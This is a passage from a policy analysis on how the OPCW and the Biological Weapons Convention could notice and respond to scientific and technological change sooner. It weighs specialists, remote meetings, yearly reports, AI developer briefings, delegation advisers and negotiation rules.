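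In 2024, the OPCW's board suggested the smaller step of employing or borrowing specialists in subjects such as AI and synthetic biology. Specialists who follow a field every week could notice a change between meetings. At the same session, the board's chair suggested red-teaming new technologies, meaning that experts would try to misuse them to find their limits. Both ideas address the delay in noticing changes, but red-teaming would also create information hazards.

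Remote meetings shorten assessment. The AI panel met 60 times in four months, which it could hardly have done in person, and the OPCW's group met online every two weeks to continue its work between its three main sessions. Remote meetings also save travel money, which matters most to countries that struggle to send anyone to Geneva. But sensitive details are harder to protect online, and people who have never met in person may find it harder to settle a serious disagreement. The BWC draft sensibly combines formal meetings in Geneva with informal ones online.

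Yearly reports would get findings to delegates sooner. If findings arise evenly over a five-year cycle and delegates receive them only at the end, the average wait is 30 months (60 ÷ 2). With a report every year, it falls to six. This would help a government willing to act alone, such as one revising its laboratory rules. It would help joint action much less if the yearly meeting could only note the report.

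Briefings by AI developers could help states notice changes sooner, since the companies know what their models can do before anyone else. The United Nations panel said that regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists is critical, and found the existing venues partial and ad hoc. BWC delegates had a 45-minute briefing of this kind in August 2026. However, a company chooses what to show, and it may have reasons to exaggerate a model's abilities or play down its dangers. The OPCW group's advice was better in this respect because it recommended that the OPCW run its own technical assessments and practical exercises as well as keep in regular contact with developers.

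The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* proposes bringing technical experts into diplomatic work. A biologist in the delegation could explain a report on the day it arrived and tell her ambassador which objections were scientific. This could shorten delivery and negotiation, but it would favour countries that can spare a biologist. Sharing one adviser among several small delegations might be more realistic.

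Most of these proposals would barely shorten the longest delay in the BWC, which is the negotiation between governments, because they improve the steps before it. To shorten the negotiation, states would have to decide in advance what action a report can trigger. They did this once, when they agreed that a simple majority could call a conference on the VEREX report about verification. Negotiations began within about a year of the experts' last session but later failed.
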